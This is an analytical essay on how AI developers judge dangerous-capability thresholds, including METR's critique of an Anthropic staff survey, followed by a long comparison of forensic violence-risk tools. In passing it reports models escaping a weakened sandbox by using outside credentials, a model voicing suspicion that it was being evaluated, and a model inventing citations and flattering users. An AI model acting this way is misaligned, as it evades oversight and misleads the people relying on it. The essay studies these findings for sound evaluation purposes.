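The survey was also the main evidence on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, the company's first under version 3.0 of its policy. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agrees with that conclusion but finds the evidence inadequate to establish it. METR called an objection "significant" if it added meaningful uncertainty without changing the main conclusion, and "minor" if it was very unlikely to affect that conclusion.

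| METR's objection | Severity |
|---|---|
| The lowest answer on offer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)" | Significant |
| People may be poor judges of how AI affects their own work | Significant |
| AI could greatly speed up research before it automates all of it | Significant |
| Anthropic did not argue why AI research should be the first dangerous field to be automated | Significant |
| The wording of the survey could steer staff towards low answers | Minor |
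| Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk | Minor |
| Only 16 people answered | Minor |

The answer scale is the most serious fault. An employee who put the chance at 1% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 49%, so readers could not tell these estimates apart even if all sixteen employees were excellent judges.

The survey's wording was a further problem because staff could easily infer from it which answer the company expected. Anthropic titled the survey "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and stated at the top of it that the results would help rule that level in or out. The key question was in a table of capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

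METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five people it contacted, although METR saw only summaries of the conversations. Even without pressure, following up only with people who answered yes creates a bias, because any corrections can only lower the number of yes answers. If those five misread the question, some of the other eleven may have misread it in the opposite direction, and Anthropic did not go back to them.

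One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic judged that this person "was clearly answering something different", and wrote in the Risk Report that no participant believed the model met the threshold. In the original version of its review, METR (2026) objected that this counted a missing answer as a no. An accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not directly answer. METR dropped the objection from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

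If METR had relied only on the original Risk Report, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. Anthropic privately shared more evidence, including examples of Opus 4.6's mistakes, which METR found useful but insufficient. METR came to agree because of its own testing and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Public use is good evidence about Opus 4.6, but it came too late for the decision, because a developer has to classify a model before releasing it.

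METR had already criticised the survey when it reviewed a separate Anthropic report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) argues that such a small survey would not reliably catch worrying new capabilities. It also notes that Anthropic made few falsifiable predictions about which long tasks the model could complete. Outsiders could have tested such predictions.

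Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review of the automated-research section. It asked for no redactions, and it allowed METR to reveal that the review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never been published. METR wants future agreements to cover only redactions. The published review is critical, which suggests that the veto did little harm in this case, but outside review is a weak check if the company being reviewed can block it.

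### How accurate are experts about AI?

METR's doubts about the respondents come partly from its own experiment. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) followed 16 developers on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI than without it.

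The slowdown finding is now out of date because it concerned the tools of early 2025. In February 2026, METR reported signs that AI had begun to make developers faster. It did not trust its new estimates, however, because many developers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI and kept those tasks out of the study. The finding about self-assessment has held up better. Experienced developers misjudged the effect of a tool they had just used, on work they knew well.

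If Anthropic's staff overrate AI in the same way, the survey would have erred on the side of caution. But experts may underrate AI when they forecast its progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Anthropic's question required staff to assess what the model could do now and predict what three months of better scaffolding would add. The errors in these two judgements may partly cancel out, but nobody knows which is larger. METR especially doubted that people who had spent little time with a model could judge the upper limit of what it might do. Anthropic probably included more such people by recruiting beyond its heaviest users. On the kernel test, an experimental scaffold more than doubled the model's best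 result, and staff might have had to foresee a gain of that size.

METR's trial and the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys are indirect evidence about experts, because neither measured how often experts correctly judge whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

### Reasons that others can check

Anthropic has used judgement better in assessing biological risk, which it divides into two levels. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. CB-2 is the threshold for new weapons. Anthropic reworded CB-2 in May 2026, and later judged "with some uncertainty", in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, that the model was at CB-1 but below CB-2.

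Three weeks later Anthropic reached the same verdict on Claude Opus 5.5 and gave a more specific reason. It found only modest differences between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 across the biological evaluations. Opus 5.5 had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered "disqualifying for CB-2" in Mythos 5.1, and these weaknesses limited its ability to substitute for scarce experts.

This reasoning connects the evidence to the threshold. CB-2 requires a model that can substitute for an expert, certain failures prevent a model from doing so, and Opus 5.5 still has those failures. A critic can dispute whether the failures matter or test whether they are still there. By the same reasoning, the verdict would be weaker for a model without those failures. But the reasoning depends on Anthropic having been right about Mythos 5.1.

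It also matters whether a weakness is easy to work around. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 5 checked its own work unproductively and over-engineered because it had a poor sense of how much a task requires. A skilled user might be able to compensate for both weaknesses.

Anthropic kept this form of reasoning for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. The system card, quoted at length in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes an exercise in which teams used the model on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model, though METR's trial gives reason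 to be cautious about such statements. But no report in the exercise to date has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing literature with only shallow relevance and overrating the novelty of small variations on existing work.

thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 did not reach CB-2, but asks what result would have put it there. Anthropic named the weaknesses without saying how far they would have to shrink. The estimated time saved almost doubled from one model to the next and the classification stayed the same. That may well be right, since a faster route to an unfeasible plan is not much of a threat, but without a stated limit the same argument could clear one model after another. thezvi calls the process "vibes" while also thinking that it usually leads to good decisions. He had a related complaint about the August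 2026 Risk Report. In thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, he argues that Anthropic essentially conceded some of his objections and then left its conclusions unchanged.

Anthropic's judgement about automated research was harder to defend. Doubling the pace of its AI progress would cross the threshold, and the company wrote in the Mythos 5.2 card that it did not believe internal use of the model was doing this. thezvi cites a central estimate of a 1.88-fold acceleration, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. In 32 of 100 refits of the data, the acceleration was at least twofold. On these numbers, the pace had probably not doubled, but nobody could rule out that it had.

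The day after the release, Anthropic disclosed in an updated S-1, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. Expected acceleration also counts toward the threshold, so the statements in the system card and the S-1 can both be true. But anyone who read only the system card would have had the wrong impression of whether Anthropic had met the threshold.

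### When a developer cannot rule a capability out

Developers can also respond to doubt by treating the model as if it had the capability, which is called precautionary classification. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave the level of help with biological weapons that requires ASL-3 protections, so it released the model with those protections. Two months later, OpenAI applied its High safeguards for biology to ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and uses software on a person's behalf, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

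In February 2026, OpenAI extended the approach to cybersecurity and, as a precaution, treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High. In August it said it could not rule out the next level, Critical, for GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. It formally classed Astra as Critical on 1 September.

Precautionary classification reverses the burden of proof. The developer no longer needs evidence that a model is dangerous before it adds safeguards, but it does need evidence that the model is not dangerous before it leaves them off. How much evidence it needs depends on the costs of the two possible errors. Let *p* be the chance that the model has the capability, *M* the cost of missing it and *F* the cost of unnecessary safeguards. Safeguards are worth adding when

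*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the developer should add safeguards once the chance passes 50%. If a miss is 99 times as bad, it should add them once the chance passes 1%. No developer can measure *M* and *F* precisely, but *M* is far larger when the possible harm is a catastrophe. The lowest answer in Anthropic's survey covered everything from 0% to 50%, so Anthropic could not use it to tell whether the safeguards were worth adding.

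The higher autonomy level required ASL-3 security, which Opus 4.6 already had, and a written case that Anthropic had reduced the risks from a model with misaligned goals. Anthropic maintained that Opus 4.6 was below that level, but it still prepared a report on sabotage risks to meet the second requirement, and compared this to its caution over Opus 4. A wrong answer from the sixteen staff would therefore have changed fairly little in practice.

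Anthropic was less cautious about biology. In the same system card, it wrote that ruling out the next biological threshold was less clear than it would like and that substantial uncertainty remained, but it kept the model under ASL-3. Developers seem more likely to respond to doubt with precaution when the extra safeguards are already in place or easy to add.

Much of the burden falls on legitimate users. Constantin reports that Anthropic kept blocking virology and toxicology even after it loosened Claude Fable 5's biology filters. Fable 5.2, the generally available version of Mythos 5.2, still blocks most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Early testing showed about 40% fewer biology blocks than with Fable 5.1, and Anthropic considers the safeguards just as robust. If they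 are, the earlier filters blocked many requests without improving safety.

Precaution also makes a classification less informative. When Anthropic writes that it will "treat" Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, a reader cannot tell whether tests demonstrated the capability or merely failed to exclude it. Developers also tend to carry the label over to later models, which gives them less reason to find out whether the original classification was correct. thezvi thinks it sensible that Opus 5 counts as past every threshold that earlier models did, and for safety it probably is.

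### Evidence that no test captures

The decision about Opus 4.6 seems to have been right despite the survey's faults. If Anthropic had classified the model by its high automated test scores alone, it would have declared that the model could replace a junior researcher, which neither METR nor the company's staff believed. The people who worked with the model every day had seen it fail in ways the tests did not measure.

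More than a dozen virologists, immunologists and other experts questioned Opus 4.6 about every stage of a biological attack, from the first idea to dissemination. They generally agreed that it made research faster and broader. They also found that it invented citations, flattered the user and was poor at telling valuable ideas from implausible ones. A test that marks each answer as right or wrong could easily miss that last weakness, which matters a great deal to someone choosing which plan to pursue.

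Judgement also lets a developer respond to a threat for which it has no threshold. Anthropic's policy had no formal threshold for cyberattacks when it released Opus 4.6. The model solved nearly every challenge in Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises, and internal testers saw signs of skills they had expected to appear later. The company had also caught criminals using its models for extortion and disrupted a partly AI-automated espionage campaign that it believed a state had sponsored. It responded by speeding up its detection of misuse and giving itself the option of blocking malicious traffic in real time. No test score required these measures, so the company could also have chosen to do nothing.

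Some scores also need interpretation before they can be used. Anthropic put Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a model, and most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that the model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. The test measured behaviour rather than dangerous capability, and the result would count as a large improvement under a simple cut-off. But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than earlier recent Claude models that it was being evaluated, and Anthropic concedes that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The company therefore considers the score alongside monitoring during training, transcripts of internal use, outside testing and research into the network's inner workings.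 Nobody yet has a tested rule for how far to discount the 3.1%, so that is a matter of judgement.

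## How do forensic risk instruments work, and which kind has predicted better?

Forensic psychologists have compared the ratings from both actuarial and SPJ tools with what the assessed people later did. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) is one of the best-studied actuarial instruments, and the HCR-20 (Historical, Clinical, Risk Management-20) is the most widely used SPJ tool.

### The VRAG: twelve items and a sum

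The developers of the VRAG studied 618 violent offenders with mental disorders from a secure hospital at Penetanguishene in Canada. They followed the men for an average of 6.8 years after discharge, and 31% were charged with or convicted of a new violent offence. *Replicating the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide* (Rossegger, Endrass and colleagues, 2014) describes how the developers then looked for characteristics that distinguished the men who reoffended from the rest. They gave more points to the characteristics that distinguished the two groups more sharply.

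The points below come from the State of Tennessee's *Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) Sex Offender Risk Appraisal Guide (SORAG)*, a form for scoring people soon after admission. The "index offence" is the offence that led to the assessment.

| Item | Lowers the score | Raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Lived with both biological parents to age 16 | Yes: −2 | No: +3 |
| Problems at elementary school | None: −1 | Slight or moderate: +2; severe: +5 |
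| Signs of alcohol problems, out of five | None: −1 | Three: +1; four or five: +2 |
| Marital status | Ever married or cohabited for six months: −2 | Never: +1 |
| Non-violent criminal record | None: −2 | Substantial: +3 |
| Failure on an earlier conditional release | – | Yes: +3 |
| Age at index offence | 39 or over: −5; 34–38: −2; 28–33: −1 | 26 or under: +2 |
| Injury to the victim | Death: −2 | Treated and released: +1; slight or none: +2 |
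| Female victim | Yes: −1 | No: +1 |
| Personality disorder | No: −2 | Yes: +3 |
| Schizophrenia | Yes: −3 | No: +1 |
| Psychopathy Checklist score | 10–14: −1; lower scores subtract more | 25–34: +4; 35 or over: +12 |

The last item is the total score from another instrument, on which an assessor rates traits such as lack of remorse. This item can add more points than any two other items combined.

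Some of the weights seem counterintuitive. A man scores lower if he killed his victim than if he left the victim unhurt, and a diagnosis of schizophrenia also lowers his score. The score measures his risk relative to the other men in the hospital, all violent offenders and many seriously ill, not relative to the general public. The developers could also include an item that predicted violence without explaining why it did, so some items may predict it only in the sample used to develop the instrument. *Discrimination and Calibration Properties of the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide–Revised* lists the items in the revised instrument, which no longer include schizophrenia, the victim's sex or the victim's injury.

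Suppose a man of 25 put another man in hospital. He grew up with one parent (+3 points), had moderate problems at school (+2), shows three signs of alcohol problems (+1), has never married (+1) and has a substantial non-violent record (+3). He has never failed on conditional release (0). His age adds 2 points, the victim's sex adds 1 and the victim's injury adds 0. He has a personality disorder (+3), does not have schizophrenia (+1) and scores 24 on the Psychopathy Checklist (0). His total is 17.

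The assessor then looks up the total in a table of nine categories, often called bins:

| Category | Score | Share of the original sample | Violent again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −22 or lower | 1.8% | 0% |
| 2 | −21 to −15 | 11.5% | 8% |
| 3 | −14 to −8 | 16.3% | 12% |
| 4 | −7 to −1 | 18.0% | 17% |
| 5 | 0 to 6 | 18.8% | 35% |
| 6 | 7 to 13 | 15.5% | 44% |
| 7 | 14 to 20 | 12.0% | 55% |
| 8 | 21 to 27 | 4.7% | 76% |
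| 9 | 28 or higher | 1.5% | 100% |

A score of 17 puts him in category 7, where 55% of the men in the original sample were violent again. If he had committed the same offence at 40, he would have scored 10 and been in category 6. Once the items are scored, the assessor cannot adjust the result.

The 100% rate in the highest category comes from only about nine men (1.5% of 618). When Rossegger and colleagues scored 206 offenders in Zurich and followed each for seven years, three of the seven men in that category were violent again. The VRAG still ranked people fairly well, with an AUC of 0.72, but the published probabilities were too high in five of the nine categories. Only 18% of the Zurich men were violent again, against 31% in Canada, and the published probabilities are not adjusted for such differences between populations.

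Static-99R, which is used for men who have committed sexual offences, works in the same way. Its ten items include age on release, earlier sexual offences and whether any victim was a stranger.

### The HCR-20: twenty factors and seven steps

The current HCR-20, version 3, came out in 2013. It covers the following factors:

| Scale | Factors |
|---|---|
| Historical (problems at any time) | Violence; other antisocial behaviour; relationships; employment; substance use; major mental disorder; personality disorder; traumatic experiences; violent attitudes; response to treatment or supervision |
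| Clinical (recent problems) | Insight; violent thoughts or intent; symptoms of major mental disorder; instability; response to treatment or supervision |
| Risk management (problems to expect) | Professional services and plans; living situation; personal support; response to treatment or supervision; stress or coping |

Half of the factors can change, whereas nearly all of those in the VRAG are fixed by the time of the assessment. The manual recommends a new assessment at least every six to twelve months, and sooner after an important change, such as the start of unsupervised leave.

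*Violence Risk Assessment with the HCR-20V3 in Legal Contexts* (2022) describes the seven steps. To illustrate each one, suppose a man has committed three assaults, each while drunk and soon after losing a job.

1. The rater gathers information about the case.
2. The rater scores the presence of each factor. Violence, employment and substance use are all clearly present here.
3. The rater judges how relevant each factor is to this man's future violence: low, moderate or high. His unstable relationships may be present but of low relevance, because they had no part in the assaults. Drink and unemployment are highly relevant.
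4. The rater writes the formulation. Losing a job leads him to drink heavily, and when drunk he reads ordinary remarks as insults.
5. The rater describes scenarios. He might lose his next job and hit a former colleague, or he might do the same with a weapon.
6. The rater recommends ways to manage the risk, such as treatment for alcohol problems and closer supervision if he becomes unemployed.
7. The rater records a final opinion of low, moderate or high risk.

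The manual has no rule for getting from the ratings in the second step to the opinion in the seventh. SPJ's developers, who designed it in the 1990s, had four main objections to actuarial tools. The weights depend on the sample that produced them. A fixed list leaves out facts that may matter greatly in a particular case. Most actuarial items are historical, so a man's score can hardly fall however well he responds to treatment. And a total score gives no guidance on what to do about the risk.

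A cut-off on the HCR-20 would bring these problems back. Two men with the same total might need different plans, and a man with a low total might have one factor, such as a stated intention to kill someone, that makes his case urgent. *Evaluation of a Model of Violence Risk Assessment Among Forensic Psychiatric Patients* explains that the final rating also depends on how factors interact and how well staff are likely to manage them. "High risk" on the HCR-20 therefore partly describes how much intervention a person needs.

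Some assessors do not follow the HCR-20 manual. Reviewers searched 546 court cases from seven countries and found several in which an assessor had reported the HCR-20 total and given a reoffending rate for it, in one case 93% over seven and a half years. Defence lawyers in these cases did not object, although the HCR-20 has no official norms that would support such a figure.

### Fixed rules against unstructured judgement

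This literature tends to mix up two questions: whether a fixed rule predicts better than a clinician working from experience alone, and whether an actuarial tool predicts better than SPJ. There is more evidence on the first question, and it is older and more one-sided.

Until the mid-1970s, clinicians relied almost entirely on their own judgement to predict violence. *Risk Assessment for Future Offending* (Heilbrun, Fairfax-Columbo et al., 2017) reports that studies from the 1970s found them wrong about roughly two-thirds of the people they expected to be violent. Later research put the figure at 47%. *On the Ethics and Practicalities of Artificial Intelligence, Risk Assessment, and Race* (Hogan, Davidge and Corabian, 2021) describes the Baxstrom cohort, patients whom professionals had kept in secure hospitals as dangerous until a US Supreme Court decision led to their transfer. Few of them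 turned out to be violent.

Any method produces many false alarms when the base rate is low, so these error rates do not show that a formula would have done better. The fair test is to give the clinician and the formula the same cases.

Meehl's 1954 book collected about twenty such comparisons, and in nearly all of them the formula did as well as the clinicians or better. Grove and colleagues published the full analysis of their 136 studies in 2000. According to Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment*, an overview for practitioners, the statistical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average and much more accurate in around a third of the comparisons. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) found a 13% advantage for statistical prediction across 67 studies, and a 17% advantage for predicting violence or crime.

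These averages are modest, and in many studies the two methods performed about equally well. The case for formulas is that they seldom predict worse than clinicians and take little effort to apply. Much of the older research on violence was also poor. Many studies never asked clinicians for a prediction and used the decisions of courts or hospitals instead.

A newer meta-analysis, *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments in predicting violent* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025), avoids that problem by including only studies that compared a tool directly with unstructured judgement. The researchers registered their plan in advance and found 31 studies with 45,673 risk judgements. Total scores on the tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unstructured judgements, and the result held after the researchers allowed for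 weak study designs and for differences in population and setting. This is the best evidence available on the question, and it supports Meehl.

Two experiments with lay people, described in Slobogin's *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* (2026), suggest why unaided judgement does badly. Dressel and Farid gave people short descriptions of defendants, listing only a few features that were all strongly related to reoffending, and told them after each answer whether they were right. People were correct about 62% of the time, and COMPAS, an actuarial tool that American courts use, was correct 65% of the time. Lin and colleagues repeated the exercise without feedback, and people did much worse than the tool. With longer and more detailed descriptions, people did barely better than chance, while the statistical model stayed well ahead.

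Clinicians who work from a thick file and rarely learn what happened to earlier patients are in the same position as Lin's subjects. So are experts who assess a frontier model, because they read a lot of varied material about it and seldom learn whether their last verdict was correct.

### Actuarial tools against structured professional judgement

None of this counts directly against SPJ, because its raters work through a fixed list with written definitions. Meta-analyses that cover both kinds of tool have mostly found little difference in how well they predict. Palo Alto University's overview summarises those by Guy (2008), Singh, Grann and Fazel (2011), and Fazel and colleagues (2012). Yang, Wong and Coid (2010) addressed the same question using only studies that had tested more than one tool, so differences between populations could not easily explain the results. *Violence risk assessment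 instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) reviews studies of people discharged from secure hospitals.

| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Guy (2008) | 113 studies of SPJ tools | Final SPJ ratings about as accurate as actuarial scores |
| Yang, Wong and Coid (2010) | 28 studies, nine tools | All nine at about the same moderate level |
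| Singh, Grann and Fazel (2011) | 68 studies, 25,980 people, nine tools | Similar accuracy; tools made for a specific population did better |
| Fazel and colleagues (2012) | 73 samples, 24,827 people | Type of tool made no significant difference |
| Ogonah and colleagues (2023) | Studies published up to November 2022 | HCR-20 version 2, VRAG and Static-99 performed similarly |

The last result comes from Palo Alto University's *Exploring Tools to Evaluate Violence Risk in Forensic Psychiatric Contexts*, which also reports that 38% of the studies had small samples and 88% concerned mostly men.

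Neither kind of tool is very accurate. Slobogin puts most AUCs above 0.6 and very few above 0.75. National Elf Service's *Risk assessment tools do not accurately predict the risk of repeat offending* reports that 24% of the people in Fazel and colleagues' analysis, who came from 13 countries, offended over an average of about four years. The tools are better at picking out people who are probably safe than people who are probably dangerous. Of those the violence tools rated higher risk, 41% went on to commit a violent offence, while 91% of those rated low risk did not.

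The tie between SPJ and actuarial tools is also less informative than it seems. SPJ is supposed to end in a reasoned judgement, but researchers have mostly tested it by adding up the items. *The empirical evidence base for the use of the HCR-20* counts 191 studies of version 2, of which 176 relied on summed scores. When such a study finds that the HCR-20 predicts as well as the VRAG, it is comparing two summed scores. The HCR-20 sum has no weights fitted to a particular sample, so the result suggests that elaborate weights add little, but it doesn't show whether the rater's judgement was any good.

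Fewer studies have tested the judgement itself, and most support it. A 2014 review by Douglas and colleagues found support for the final ratings in 30 of 34 published studies. In 15 of the 17 studies that examined both, the final rating improved on predictions from the item scores alone. Strub and colleagues found the same with version 3, among 56 offenders and 50 psychiatric patients in Canada. However, Douglas is the lead author of version 3, and many of these studies were small.

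Researchers have studied the later steps even less. None of the 21 studies of version 3 examined scenario planning or the management plan. Practitioners often prefer SPJ mainly because it helps them prevent violence, which is the purpose of these steps.

Actuarial tools give a probability that others can compare with what happens, an advantage that the AUC does not measure. Rossegger and colleagues made this comparison for the VRAG in Zurich and found that the tool was badly calibrated there. A court that hears "high risk" from an SPJ rater does not know whether the rater means 30% or 80%, and another rater may mean something else.

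The evidence suggests, but does not establish, that predictive accuracy comes mostly from the fixed list of items and that the way of combining them hardly matters. It is inconclusive because in most HCR-20 studies the researchers used their own formula to combine the items.

### Do overrides help?

An actuarial tool with an override seems like a sensible compromise. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts with high confidence that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula.

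Overrides have tended to make predictions worse. Slobogin reviews research on "adjusted actuarial" assessments, in which the evaluator changes the tool's result to account for other facts, and concludes that the changes often reduce accuracy. Some changes are based on speculation, and others count the same fact twice, as when an evaluator raises the estimate because of a long criminal record that the formula already includes. He cites a study by Angelova and colleagues of American bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. When they did, about 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better.

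Professionals evidently see exceptional facts that justify overriding an instrument far more often than such facts occur. Slobogin would allow an adjustment only if valid research supports it and the instrument's developers had not already considered and rejected the factor. This would rule out most overrides, including some good ones based on facts too rare for anyone to have researched.

The findings on overrides seem to conflict with those on the HCR-20, where the rater's final opinion improved on the item scores. One possible explanation is that the HCR-20 total is easier to improve on, because it is a plain sum that was never meant to be used, whereas a VRAG score already uses weights fitted to outcomes. Another is that HCR-20 raters judge the relevance of every factor in every case, while an override is often a reaction to one striking detail. Nobody seems to have tested these explanations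 against each other. The favourable HCR-20 results may also be partly due to who carried out the studies.

### How far raters agree

A fixed rule gives the same answer for the same inputs, but people supply those inputs and may disagree about them. Researchers measure how closely people agree using statistics on which 1 means perfect agreement. Depending on the statistic, 0 means either no agreement beyond chance or no agreement at all.

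The two psychologists in Zurich reached between 0.70 and 0.89 on the VRAG. *Forecasting Stalking Recidivism Using the Guidelines for Stalking Assessment and Management (SAM)*, a separate study of stalkers, reports 0.91 for the total score. For version 3 of the HCR-20, 17 evaluations with 465 people in nine countries mostly gave figures in the 0.70s and 0.80s, which the reviewers regard as acceptable. The actuarial tool has at most a small lead, but the studies used different statistics, so their figures can't be compared exactly.

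The conditions were also favourable to agreement, because many of the raters were researchers with good files, recent training and nothing at stake. Slobogin expects agreement to be harder to achieve with SPJ than with actuarial tools, but warns that agreement also varies with actuarial tools when an item, such as a diagnosis, leaves room for interpretation.

Small disagreements between assessors can have large effects. The 25-year-old in the earlier example scored 24 on the Psychopathy Checklist. If another assessor had given him 25, his VRAG total would have risen by four points, from 17 to 21. That would have put him in category 8 and raised his published probability of new violence from 55% to 76%.

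### Scores that lean towards the side that pays

Murrie and colleagues (2013) showed that some disagreement between raters is systematic, which matters more than random disagreement. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files, and led some to believe that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution gave higher risk scores. The largest difference between the two groups was 0.85 of a standard deviation, which is a large effect. The experiment may understate the problem, because no lawyer pressed the experts for a result over months, as one might in a real case.

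Adversarial allegiance is the tendency of experts to favour the side that hired them. Experts showed this bias on both the Psychopathy Checklist and Static-99R, but more strongly on the Psychopathy Checklist, which requires more judgement. Both tools have fixed scoring rules, so a formula does not remove bias that enters through its items. The most heavily weighted item in the VRAG is the Psychopathy Checklist score.

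Bias can affect SPJ ratings at more points. *Violence Risk Assessment with the HCR-20V3 in Legal Contexts* reports a study in which trained raters with more negative attitudes towards offenders gave higher scores on the clinical and risk management scales, and higher final ratings. Few researchers have looked for allegiance effects on the HCR-20 specifically, so nobody knows whether it is more prone to them than the VRAG, or by how much.

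The experts in Murrie's study believed only briefly that one side was paying them, whereas the sixteen people Anthropic surveyed about Claude Opus 4.6 were judging their own employer's model.

### When authors test their own tools

The people who design a tool often publish the studies that validate it. Singh, Grann and Fazel (2013) compared those studies with independent ones. According to Palo Alto University, studies that a designer wrote or co-wrote reported predictive accuracy about twice as high as the independent studies did. The gap appeared for both actuarial and SPJ tools. None of the 25 studies by designers disclosed a conflict of interest, although journals required it.

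The review of the HCR-20 in legal contexts cites the same paper for nearly the opposite conclusion, that there is "no clear evidence" of authorship bias so far. The two readings are partly compatible, because designers do report better results for their own tools, but the cause is uncertain. Designers may choose flattering methods or leave disappointing results unpublished. They may also use the tool better, since they know the definitions well and train their raters carefully. Even in that case, an ordinary clinic should not expect the accuracy that the designers report.

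This weakens the evidence for both methods, and probably more so for final ratings on the HCR-20, which fewer studies have tested. People who wrote or translated the tool carried out several of those studies. The problem affects Viljoen and colleagues' comparison with unstructured judgement less, because it pooled studies of many tools and its result held up in their checks for bias.

### What the actuarial advantage depends on

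Actuarial tools predict better than unaided clinicians because their developers had many past cases, scored in the same way, with known outcomes. Developers of other tools may have too few cases, inconsistent scoring or unknown outcomes.

The VRAG's 618 cases included about 190 men who were violent again. That was enough to choose twelve items and separate the middle categories, but not to estimate the rate of violence reliably in the highest one. For a rarer outcome, the developers would have needed a far larger sample to observe it about as many times. Scoring must also stay the same from the original sample to the new case, which allegiance and vague definitions can prevent. Past cases go out of date, and Slobogin wants regular audits because changes in policing, the population or alternatives to prison can all alter how often people reoffend.

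Outcomes are the hardest part, because the assessment can change them. Hogan and colleagues contrast violence prediction with reading a chest X-ray, where the radiologist's opinion doesn't affect whether the patient has a tumour, so a later test can show whether the opinion was correct. In their hypothetical case, an algorithm flags a man as about to become violent, and the police find that he has a gun and a history of reading about school shootings. They take him to hospital and no violence follows. If researchers record the prediction as false, the algorithm learns to ignore the signs that may have saved lives. If they record it as true, their only evidence is their confidence in the prediction. The VRAG's developers could avoid much of this difficulty because the men in their sample had left the hospital and most were free to reoffend.

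SPJ also depends on outcome data, but less directly. An HCR-20 rater can reach a verdict without a table of outcomes, and so can assess a person for whom no such table exists. But the twenty factors the rater considers come from decades of research on who became violent. A list of factors that nobody had checked against outcomes would make raters more consistent, but the judgements they agreed on might be wrong.

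Precautions can hide the outcome for AI models too. If a company restricts a model because it might help someone make a biological weapon, and no attack follows, the company still does not know whether the model was dangerous.

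## How do forensic instruments deal with base rates?

The VRAG gives a man who scores 17 a 55% chance of being violent again. That figure comes from a Canadian sample in which 31% of the men were violent again, so it is probably too high where violence is rarer, as in Zurich, where Rossegger and colleagues found a rate of 18%. Users of actuarial tools can allow for this by changing the table that turns scores into probabilities. SPJ has no such table and leaves the rater to judge how much weight to give the base rate.

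### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a probability. It is simplest when written in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For example, a probability of 20% is odds of 0.25.

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × multiplier

multiplier = P(evidence, if the person will be violent) / P(evidence, if the person will not)

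In Roychowdhury and Adshead's example of 1,000 psychiatric patients, assessors rated 90% of the violent patients high risk and 10% of the others, so a high rating multiplies the odds of violence by nine. Statisticians call this multiplier the likelihood ratio. With 100 violent patients and 900 non-violent ones, the odds before the rating are 1 to 9. A high rating raises them to 1 to 1, or a 50% probability. Counting the patients gives the same answer, since 90 of the 180 rated high risk are violent.

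### When a valid test adds errors

In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) argued that a test is worth using only if it leads to more correct decisions than using the base rate alone. When an outcome is rare, it is hard for a test to be right more often than the prediction that the outcome will never happen.

Among the 1,000 patients, the assessment makes 100 errors: 10 missed cases and 90 false alarms. Predicting that nobody will be violent also produces 100 errors. If only 50 of the patients will be violent, the assessment misses 5 and wrongly flags 95, which is still 100 errors, but the blanket prediction produces only 50. The assessment now makes twice as many errors as the blanket prediction, even though it is as valid as before.

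In general, acting on a high rating reduces the total number of errors only if

base-rate odds × multiplier > 1

or, in other words, if more than half of the people with that rating will be violent. Westbury (2010), in *Bayes' Rule for Clinicians*, sets out the algebra behind this argument, which Meehl and Rosen only alluded to.

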